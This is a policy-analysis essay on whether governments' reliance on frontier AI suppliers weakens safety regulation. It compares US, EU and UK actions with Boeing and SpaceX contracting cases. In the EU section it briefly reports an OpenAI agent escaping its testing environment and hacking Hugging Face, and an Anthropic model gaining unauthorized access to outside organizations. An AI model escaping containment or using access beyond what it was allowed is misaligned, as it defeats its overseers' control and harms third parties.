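Congress has not reached agreement on its many AI proposals. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at "mitigating harms." One bill that directly targets frontier models, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, has repeatedly stalled in committee.

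The administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In March 2026 it published a policy framework that, in Just Security's reading, aimed to discourage Congress from overseeing frontier AI development and to override state laws on it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override certain state AI laws for three years and create a federal system. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

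The Justice Department has even taken a supplier's side in court. It intervened in xAI's lawsuit to block a Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems, the law firm Pillsbury reports. By then the Pentagon was a customer for xAI's Grok. But Colorado's law is not about dangerous frontier models, and the administration opposes state AI laws in general, so it might well have intervened even if xAI had never sold anything to the government.

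### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do. California also requires developers to report how they are reducing the risk of catastrophes, which it defines as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law lets a regulator stop a release or demand particular safeguards, so both give regulators much less power than the Commerce Department used in June.

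California also buys from one of the companies its law covers. Governor Gavin Newsom's office has promoted a "partnership" that offers state agencies and local governments a 50% discount on Claude, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The discount does not show how many agencies use Claude or how much they would lose without it. New York's purchases from the frontier companies are harder to trace.

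The contrast with the federal government fits the idea that dependence weakens regulation, since neither state uses AI to fight wars and both have passed laws. But disclosure places little burden on developers or their customers. A California agency can keep using Claude while Anthropic writes a report. The states would provide a stronger test of this idea if they tried to delay new models.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Critics objected to measuring a model's risk by the computing power used to train it, and feared that the shutdown requirement would discourage open models. These objections were about the developers and the technology, and had no obvious connection to the state's own need for AI.

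### Other explanations for light regulation

Trump gave the most direct explanation when he refused to sign the May draft. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to avoid anything that would "get in the way of that lead," meaning the American lead in AI. He did not mention any agency's need for the models. But competition with China overlaps with the government's dependence on AI firms, because one way to stay ahead is to give the military better AI. An official who says a rule would help China might be thinking about the economy, the military or both.

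Ideology is a simpler explanation than dependence. Trump set out to free AI companies from government constraints on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Pentagon announced its first frontier AI awards six months later. Dependence is therefore unlikely to have started the policy, though it could have helped keep it in place.

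POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic alone took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter, more than 2,000 times what all three spent on lobbying. The figures also leave out Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, as well as campaign donations. Not all the money went toward weaker rules. POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight, although the head of one AI safety group told it that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Records of meetings and drafts would be better evidence of influence than spending totals, which don't show which clauses lobbyists changed.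 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all commented on a draft of the August framework, so they at least had a clear opportunity to influence it.

As Lindblom's theory predicts, officials may also fear that regulation will hurt investment and growth. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after Democrats won the November midterm elections. If investors sold partly because they expected stricter rules, officials have seen how expensive even the prospect of regulation can be. But share prices fall for many reasons, and a drop in November can't explain decisions made in the spring.

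Several of these explanations could be true at once. The following evidence would help to separate them.

| Explanation | What would favor it |
|---|---|
| Competition with China | Officials oppose limits even on models that no agency uses, and soften if China accepts similar limits |
| Ideology | Policy changes with the party in power, even if government use of AI stays the same |
| Lobbying | Officials drop specific clauses after companies object, including clauses that would cost agencies nothing |
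| Investment and growth | Officials protect large AI investors even when those companies sell little to the government |
| Dependence | The agencies that rely most on a model resist limits on it most, and relent once they have a replacement |

### How well dependence fits the record

The administration moved toward oversight in the spring of 2026, just as government use of AI was growing quickly. If reliance had been the main influence on policy, the administration should have moved away from oversight. The change most likely came because Mythos made the danger of cyberattacks much more concrete, which raised the value of a safety rule. That could have hidden a growing reluctance among officials to regulate, but reliance did not prevent them from acting.

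Differences between agencies should be better evidence of whether dependence weakens regulation. Braun's theory of infrastructural power, applied to AI, predicts that the Pentagon and the NSA, the heaviest government users of frontier AI, would be the most eager to end restrictions on a model they needed. But Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), published on June 27, that the two had yet to approve Fable's return, although other agencies had decided it was safe.

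This counts against the theory only a little. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products and was fighting the company in court, so it lost almost nothing when Fable was kept off the market. Lutnick had also just allowed some agencies to use Mythos 5 again. If the NSA was one of them, it could take its time over the public version. A fairer test would be a restriction that the Pentagon could not exempt itself from, on a model it wanted to use.

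Officials did not mention agencies' needs when they publicly explained why the order was lifted. Lutnick wrote in June that Anthropic had put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and later that the approval of Fable would strengthen American leadership in AI. A Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, spoke of keeping the country ahead "while safeguarding our security." The omission is weak evidence of whether those needs influenced the decision, because it would have been embarrassing to admit that the government wanted back a product it had called dangerous.

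In May, one US official did cite the government's own use of the models, but as a reason to review them. The official said that part of the goal of early access was to let intelligence agencies "study and exploit" new models before Russia and China knew about them, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a news report reposted by the blog Simple News Channel. An agency with this goal would welcome a rule requiring companies to share models with the government, but might be much less keen on one that stopped companies from building them. Reliance may therefore make officials favor some kinds of safety rule, especially those that give their own agencies a head start.

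The closest example of officials using the government's needs to avoid a restriction is still the exception the NSA won for Mythos. But that exception was to a purchasing ban, which did not require Anthropic to make the model safer.

The next Congress will be a better test. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, while the military's use of frontier models is unlikely to fall. If they pass binding safety rules, that would suggest ideology and party control had been bigger obstacles than dependence. If they drop a rule after the Pentagon says it can't wait for new models, that would be the clearest sign yet that dependence matters. Trump could still veto a bill for his own reasons, so the reasons members of Congress and Pentagon officials give while it is being written may be more informative than whether it becomes law.

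## Governments that depend on foreign AI firms

Most governments that buy frontier models buy them from American companies. When one of them considers a safety rule, it has to think about how both the company and the US government will react. It also has fewer powers over the company than the US government does. Britain, for example, can't use the Defense Production Act to keep Claude running, and it doesn't issue the export licenses that Anthropic may need. It can still fine a company, refuse to buy from it, or keep its products off the British market.

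### When the home government can cut off supply

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models come from the two countries. A European ministry that leaves one American company will therefore probably move to another, which is subject to the same US export law. Having a second American supplier protects the ministry if the first stops serving it, but not if the US government restricts exports from both.

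This risk became real in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Buying through a large cloud platform didn't help, because the order bound Anthropic and so cut off every platform at once. The US government initially made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

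Woodward and Rogoyski don't estimate what allied governments lost. The loss may have been small because Anthropic's older models stayed available and the public model returned within three weeks. They are more concerned that Washington can restore access selectively and attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. Washington could use the same leverage to press a country to drop a safety rule, though they give no example of this.

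Woodward and Rogoyski also consider the objection that June was an aberration. Cutting off allies is expensive because the American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. It also encourages allies to find substitutes. Europe, for example, built the Galileo satellites because the United States could deny it GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Their worry is reasonable but, as they acknowledge, it generalizes from one case.

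A dependent government's best alternative may be an open-weight model that it stores and runs itself. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A government that switched to it for cyber work would lose a lot of capability but would still have a working system. The government would also need enough specialized chips to run the model, and the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next one.

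The earlier formula for an official's decision needs two more terms when the supplier is abroad:

B > C + p × L × T + h × L × H + r × R

Here h is the probability that the firm's home government cuts off supply, and H is the number of months the buyer would then need to find a substitute. Similarly, r is the probability that the home government retaliates in another way, such as with tariffs, and R is the cost of that retaliation.

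Suppose again that B is 100 and L is 20, and that the rule causes no delay, so C is 0. The company is unlikely to leave (p is 0.1) and a second supplier is ready (T is 1), so the expected loss from its leaving is 2. If h is 0.1 and H is 12, the risk of a cutoff adds 24. If r is 0.4 and R is 200, the risk of tariffs adds 80. The total of 106 exceeds B, so the official drops the rule, even though the company would very likely have accepted it. Without the risk of tariffs, the total would be 26 and the official would impose the rule. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an official may drop a rule even when the company is willing to comply.

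### What the European Union can order

The European Union regulates these companies even though it hosts almost none of them. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

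Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, meant to escalate:

- The office can demand documents, including technical descriptions and summaries of training data.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code.
- It can tell a company to fix a violation or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

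The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. If Anthropic's revenue reaches about $50 billion in 2026, the maximum fine the following year would be about $1.5 billion. That is roughly three times what the company had expected to earn from all its public-sector customers in 2026. The Commission can therefore threaten Anthropic with a much larger loss than most governments could by canceling their contracts.

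The office began using these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mätzler describes the office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

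The hardest case so far began in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, based on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). If the office had been eager to please its suppliers, it could have accepted the documents.

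However, a request for information places little burden on a company and doesn't affect European users. Withdrawing a model would be a much better test of the Commission's willingness to act. The office may also lack authority over the incidents themselves. Lawyers told Constantin that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover testing. If they are right, the office can't regulate the experiment in California that went wrong, even though it can regulate the model a company sells in Europe.

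### What Brussels delayed, and why

The European Union has softened part of the Act. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. The amendments did not change the schedule for the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

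Reliance on frontier suppliers does not explain well why Brussels delayed some AI rules and kept others on schedule. The delay mainly helps the many businesses that build or use AI for sensitive decisions, a large number of them European. The rules kept on schedule apply to a few powerful developers, most of them American. A government afraid of losing its suppliers would more likely have delayed the rules for those developers instead.

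Trade pressure is a more plausible explanation for the delay. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminum tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. The Commission had proposed the delay a few days before Lutnick spoke, so his remarks can't have caused it, but earlier threats may have influenced it. But if Washington's main aim was to protect its own AI companies, it gained little from the delay, since the rules for their models took effect on time.

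Industrial policy and poor preparation fit the record best. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That September Virkkunen still opposed a delay but stressed that technical standards and national authorities had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. They were not ready, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be its contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

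A shortage of staff could also look like reluctance to enforce the rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 by 2030. If the office rarely orders changes to a model, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is protecting a supplier or has too few staff to act.

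Braun's theory of infrastructural power suggests where reliance might eventually matter. Member states run the armies and most public services, so the Commission would lose relatively little if a model disappeared. National defense ministries and cybersecurity agencies might object much more to losing it. Anthropic has offered the European Union's own cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If the agency came to rely on Mythos, the AI Office would have to weigh the agency's loss of access before restricting the model.

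### Britain's agreements and its missing law

Britain has made more progress on agreements with AI firms than on rules for them. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, agreeing in both to explore using the companies' models in public services. It also announced a partnership with Google Cloud that July, which included training for civil servants, and an agreement with Google DeepMind in December. DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.

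Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding, and they don't show how much the government would lose if either company left. Under them, the same companies that offer Britain public services and investment also give its AI Security Institute information about the risks of their models.

UK ministers have been promising a law on frontier models since 2024 but had not put a bill before Parliament by September 2026, according to Heaton (2026) in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration, and that they also worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is unusually direct evidence that the suppliers' home government influenced another country's safety law, although it comes from unnamed sources.

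On September 14, 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation and a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its 20 recommendations included duties on both developers and the organizations that use their systems (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). Two weeks later, a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems where people use them (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

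Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centers and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. Even if Narayan were right, these obstacles would apply only to models built in Britain. They don't make the frontier models that the British government uses any safer, because those models come from abroad.

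In November, a second committee's report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed gaps that a law would fill, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and of a power to stop dangerous ones. The AI Security Institute has one of the best reputations in the field, but it can test a model before release only if the company agrees. An official who fears losing that cooperation might hesitate to propose strict rules, though no minister has given this as a reason.

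On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called for an international agreement that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. But his office's announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), contains no AI bill. In it, the office asks the companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluations. Two days earlier, Burnham had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what governments should be doing.

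The British government wants international agreement before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The argument for this is sound, since Britain can't stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States. But Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Trump told the United Nations in September he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, hours before Burnham asked the same meeting for global standards. If Britain waits for an agreement that includes the United States, Trump can delay British law by refusing to sign.

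Britain also passed up an easier way to support common rules. In September it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" between the United States, Europe and China, and may have thought signing would make this harder. He may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump. Either motive would suggest the government was more worried about Washington than about losing a supplier.

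### Whether a large market is enough

Many people who study European regulation would reply that a government can control a company based abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect." Companies follow the European Union's rules because they want to sell to its roughly 450 million people, and they often apply the same rules elsewhere because running one version of a product is cheaper. On this view, OpenAI depends on the European market at least as much as Europe depends on OpenAI.

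The European record supports this for disclosure rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the law. No leading developer has left Europe over these duties. But the duties are fairly easy to meet, so the companies' compliance doesn't show that they would accept a long delay to a new model.

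Market power also has less effect on what happens before a product goes on sale. A company that wants European customers has to make the product it sells them acceptable, but it can train and test models elsewhere and use them internally. This gap is becoming more important. According to a letter quoted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies are "now using AI to build their next models." A developer could do this without offering the new model to anyone in Europe.

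Britain is weaker evidence about the effect of market size because it hasn't tried to impose binding rules on frontier developers. Its market is smaller, at about 70 million people, but the companies already let the AI Security Institute test some models, so a law requiring them to continue would add little to their costs and give them little reason to leave. The government hasn't introduced even that law, so fear of losing suppliers is probably not the main obstacle to regulation.

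Timing may matter as much as size. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before most government use of frontier models and Trump's return to office. Its officials now only have to enforce an existing law, whereas British ministers would have to start a new dispute with a president who has threatened tariffs over digital rules.

Foreign buyers could reduce their exposure by negotiating together. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they seek standing assurances from the United States, including published criteria for cutting off models, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. These assurances would make a sudden loss of service less likely, but they would protect a government's freedom to regulate only if the United States also promised not to cut off supply or raise tariffs in response to a safety rule.

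## Defense contractors that are too important to exclude

Frontier AI contracts are only a few years old, but the US government has relied on a small group of weapons makers since the 1990s. It can fine these companies, prosecute them or bar them from new contracts. Several cases since 2003 show how much its need for them has discouraged it from using these penalties.

### From 51 prime contractors to 5

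A prime contractor sells directly to the government and manages the smaller firms that supply it with parts. During the 1990s the number of aerospace and defense primes fell from 51 to 5, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The survivors were Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon. Counts for particular weapons fell too, mostly before 1998:

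| Type of weapon | US suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Pentagon wrote that studies had found no strong correlation between consolidation among defense contractors and higher prices. It had little reason to play the problem down, because President Biden had ordered the report as part of a campaign for more competition. One likely reason the correlation isn't stronger is that the Pentagon is often the only customer for what these companies make, which gives it bargaining power too.

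Suppliers seem to gain more leverage after they have won a contract, as Williamson's account of hold-up predicts. The Pentagon awarded about 54% of its contract dollars through competition in the ten years to 2021, but for major weapons and equipment the share was usually only 15% to 40%. Some of those programs began with several bidders, but the Pentagon later extended the contracts without competition because bringing in another company no longer made economic sense. A manufacturer may also own the technical data that a competitor would need to repair or upgrade its product, a situation the Pentagon calls "vendor-lock."

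Reliance on these companies did not stop the government from regulating their mergers. In February 2022, Lockheed Martin gave up its plan to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal (Heritage Foundation, *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*). The Pentagon advises the antitrust agencies on such deals, and a buyer with few suppliers has a strong reason to oppose mergers among them. Dependence can therefore make an agency favor strict rules when those rules would preserve its choice of suppliers.

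### How exclusion works

Federal agencies have two main ways to exclude a company for misconduct. A suspension is temporary and usually lasts for the duration of an investigation or court case. Debarment is a longer ban, typically up to three years. Both apply to new contracts across the executive branch, though agencies usually let existing contracts continue. The head of an agency can also waive a ban for a compelling reason.

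Purchasing rules allow agencies to ban a company from contracts, known as debarment, only to protect the government, not to punish the company, so officials must decide whether they can trust it now. A company that has dismissed the people responsible and improved its controls may therefore keep its contracts even after a serious crime. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?* calls debarment the corporate "death penalty" and objects to using it to increase the penalty for past bribery. In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make debarment mandatory for companies that bribe foreign officials, but the Senate did not act on it.

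Stevenson and Wagoner (2011), in *FCPA Sanctions*, argue that some contractors are "too big to debar." Their main example is the British arms maker BAE Systems, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to misleading the US government about its efforts to prevent bribery and paid a $400 million fine. The government declined to debar the company because of the "collateral consequences," and awarded it more than $6 billion in contracts over the following year. Losing those contracts would probably have hurt BAE far more than the fine did, even though contract awards are not profits. Stevenson and Wagoner want the government to buy from a wider range of companies so that it can credibly threaten to exclude one of them.

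BAE was not unusual in keeping its contracts. By 2011 the government had never imposed a company-wide ban on a contractor for foreign bribery, according to POGO's *New Podcast*. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* (2015) discusses an international count by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that only 2 of 427 foreign bribery cases had led to debarment.

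These numbers support Stevenson and Wagoner's argument less than they seem to. Few of the 427 cases can have involved a supplier that a government couldn't replace, so governments evidently are lenient with replaceable companies too. Siemens, for example, pleaded guilty in 2008 to violating US anti-corruption laws, but the Pentagon's supply agency formally decided that it was still a responsible contractor. Showing that importance protects a company would require cases in which officials wanted to exclude a supplier but found that they couldn't.

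### Boeing's suspension and its waivers

On July 24, 2003, the U.S. Air Force suspended three Boeing business units and three former employees from new government contracts. An Air Force inquiry had found that Boeing held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents while the two companies were competing in 1998 to launch military satellites. The Air Force also took seven launches, worth about $1 billion, away from Boeing and gave them to Lockheed (Ray, 2003, *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket*).

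Peter Teets, the Air Force under secretary who imposed Boeing's suspension, could not recall a company receiving a stiffer penalty. A defense analyst told The Vindicator that Boeing could no longer lead the launch business "for the foreseeable future." Officials expected the suspension to last two or three months, but it lasted almost 20.

However, the Air Force waived the suspension at least three times:

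- In August 2003 it extended a contract for Boeing's Delta II rocket, which launched GPS satellites, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003).
- On September 30, 2003, it bought the launch of a spy satellite from Boeing. Teets explained that Boeing was the only company that could meet the mission's requirements, in U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II*.
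- In August 2004 it paid Boeing $54 million for four more Delta II rockets and cited national security, according to Satellite Today's *Boeing Wins $54 Million USAF Launch Contract* (2004).

Boeing lost the missions that Lockheed could fly, but the spy satellite had to leave from the West Coast, where Lockheed had no suitable launch pad. The Air Force had agreed to help Lockheed build one for $220 million, but the company could not finish it before the launch in 2005. In the model used earlier, T, the time needed to replace the supplier, was therefore more than a year for this mission, and the Air Force was already paying to shorten it.

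The Air Force lifted the suspension on March 4, 2005, while the Justice Department was still investigating. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*, Teets connected the decision to the need for two launch systems. The White House had endorsed keeping two providers that January. Boeing could compete for the 18 to 24 launches that the Air Force planned to award in early 2006. In return, it agreed to pay for an outside ethics monitor, according to SpaceNews' *U.S. Air Force Lifts Boeing Suspension With Conditions*.

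Boeing paid $615 million in 2006 to settle criminal and civil charges over the documents and other misconduct. The Air Force let it compete for contracts again, citing a "compelling national interest," according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024).

These decisions are stronger evidence than the bribery statistics that dependence leads to forbearance, because officials had the power to exclude Boeing and said they needed it. Boeing's importance got it waivers and a way back into the market, but the forbearance had limits, since Boeing still lost $1 billion of launches to its main competitor.

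### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, part of the plane's flight control system. The FAA group that decides what training pilots need had relied on incomplete and inaccurate information from Boeing.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, although Boeing was one of the military's largest suppliers. This is the nearest equivalent in the company's recent history to withholding a dangerous AI model. But the armed forces did not fly the 737 MAX, so grounding it barely affected them. The FAA might have met more resistance if the order had also grounded Air Force planes.

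The criminal case took much longer:

- In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer prosecution if the company paid a penalty, compensated victims' families and improved its compliance program.
- In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to create an adequate program to prevent fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years.
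- In December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly over how the government would choose the monitor.
- In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge, and O'Connor reluctantly dismissed it that November.
- In 2026 a federal appeals court turned down the families' challenges. Its ruling in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. It refused a rehearing on May 22, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, and its judgment took effect on June 18.

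The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million for the victims' families, and to invest at least $455 million in its own compliance, quality and safety programs. Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026) reported that payments to the families were about to begin on September 1, 2026. Split equally, the fund gives each victim's estate almost $1.3 million.

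The department said the total penalty of $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had already paid, was the maximum the law allowed, but the families disputed how it had calculated that maximum. The other terms were more clearly lenient. Boeing avoided a conviction and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." He called the department's argument that it might lose at trial "unserious" because Boeing's leaders had signed a confession. *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the families' lawyer, quotes both passages.

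Boeing's defense work is a plausible explanation for this outcome. Experts said in an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) that a conviction could have endangered the company's status as a federal contractor. But the department's detailed list of reasons in the agreement does not include national defense. Prosecutors may have had reasons they did not write down, though the Air Force had openly cited the national interest in 2006.

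The government could also have convicted Boeing and kept buying from it. After Boeing agreed to plead guilty in 2024, it began discussing with the Pentagon how to keep its contracts, according to Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge* (2024). An expert quoted by Legal Dive thought the government would almost certainly grant waivers for national security reasons. Prosecutors who expected waivers had no need to drop the charge to protect the supply of fighter jets. The military relied on Boeing both in 2024, when the Justice Department sought a guilty plea, and in 2025, when it gave up on one, so the change of administration explains the reversal better than dependence does. In *Economic Liberties Slams DOJ’s “Sweetheart Deal” with Boeing* (2025), the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, accused the Trump administration of letting Boeing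 "pay its way out of any accountability."

Dependence probably had an effect before negotiations started, because nobody seriously expected the government to debar Boeing. Without debarment, the harshest penalty for a contractor, prosecutors were left with fines and supervision. When Boeing failed to meet the terms of its first agreement, they could threaten it with a conviction but not realistically with the loss of its defense business.

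### The review of SpaceX's contracts

Elon Musk's SpaceX is the closest recent example of a supplier that officials tried to exclude and found they needed. On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*. Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft able to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but backed down.

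Four days after Trump's threat, a GSA official asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in a "scorecard" listing the value of each of their SpaceX contracts and any competitors who could do the work. Investing.com described the request in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), based on a Wall Street Journal report. Reuters' sources, cited in Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*, said officials wanted to be ready if Trump decided to punish Musk, and one source said the review was for "political ammunition." SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts.

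The officials concluded that most of these contracts were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cut, according to a July report in the Journal cited in Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025). The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and officials may also have been less inclined to cut anything because the quarrel had cooled by then. Still, the scorecards measured dependence more directly than most public evidence does, because they covered whether anyone else could do each job.

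Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned that if either Musk or the government suddenly ended the contracts, it could leave "critical gaps" in national security. Each side could seriously harm the other, but neither carried out its threat.

Trump was threatening a critic, not enforcing a safety rule, which makes the lesson for regulation less clear. Many people would be glad that the government's needs constrained him, but dependence would protect a company just as well from a penalty it deserved. Less than a year later, the same administration excluded Anthropic, whose model the Pentagon could replace within months. The contrast fits the pattern of Boeing's waivers, in which the government punished a supplier only where it had an alternative.

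### Where the comparison with AI holds

The Pentagon has three suppliers of frontier models on its classified networks, the same number as it has makers of fixed-wing aircraft. If one of the AI companies broke a testing law, officials who wanted to exclude it would face a choice like the Air Force's in 2003. They could probably move most work to the other two, but they might grant a waiver for any task that only the offender's model could do. The NSA's exception for Mythos was a waiver of this kind.

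Secrecy makes such decisions hard to check in both industries. When the Air Force waived Boeing's suspension so it could launch a spy satellite, outsiders could not judge whether Lockheed might have been able to launch it later. The government has also redacted parts of its frontier AI contracts, and outsiders know even less about what its agencies could do without.

Government and industry also share staff. Boeing's 2006 settlement covered its hiring of Darleen Druyun, an Air Force purchasing official who had negotiated the job while still handling Boeing's business. OpenAI's contract provides for its engineers to work alongside military staff. Unlike Druyun, these engineers do not award contracts, and they can teach officials a lot about the technology. But an official who hopes to work for a frontier AI company later has a reason similar to Druyun's to avoid upsetting it. AI companies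 can offer very high pay, and few other employers do comparable work.

The FAA did not buy the 737 MAX, but Boeing employees were able to mislead the agency about MCAS because they knew much more about the system than FAA staff did. A regulator of frontier models would have the same problem if it relied on developers to describe their models' dangers and could not check what they said. Keeping the regulator out of procurement would not solve this.

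### Where the comparison fails

Most AI companies depend much less on government business than defense contractors do. About a third of Boeing's 2023 revenue came from its defense division. Anthropic expected only about 1% of its 2026 revenue to come from public-sector customers. Debarment would therefore be a weaker punishment for an AI company, unless it also scared off private customers. As McNaugher expected, a company with other customers could also stop selling to the government more easily. But the government can threaten the company's much larger private business with fines or limits on sales, as the European Union can under its AI Act.

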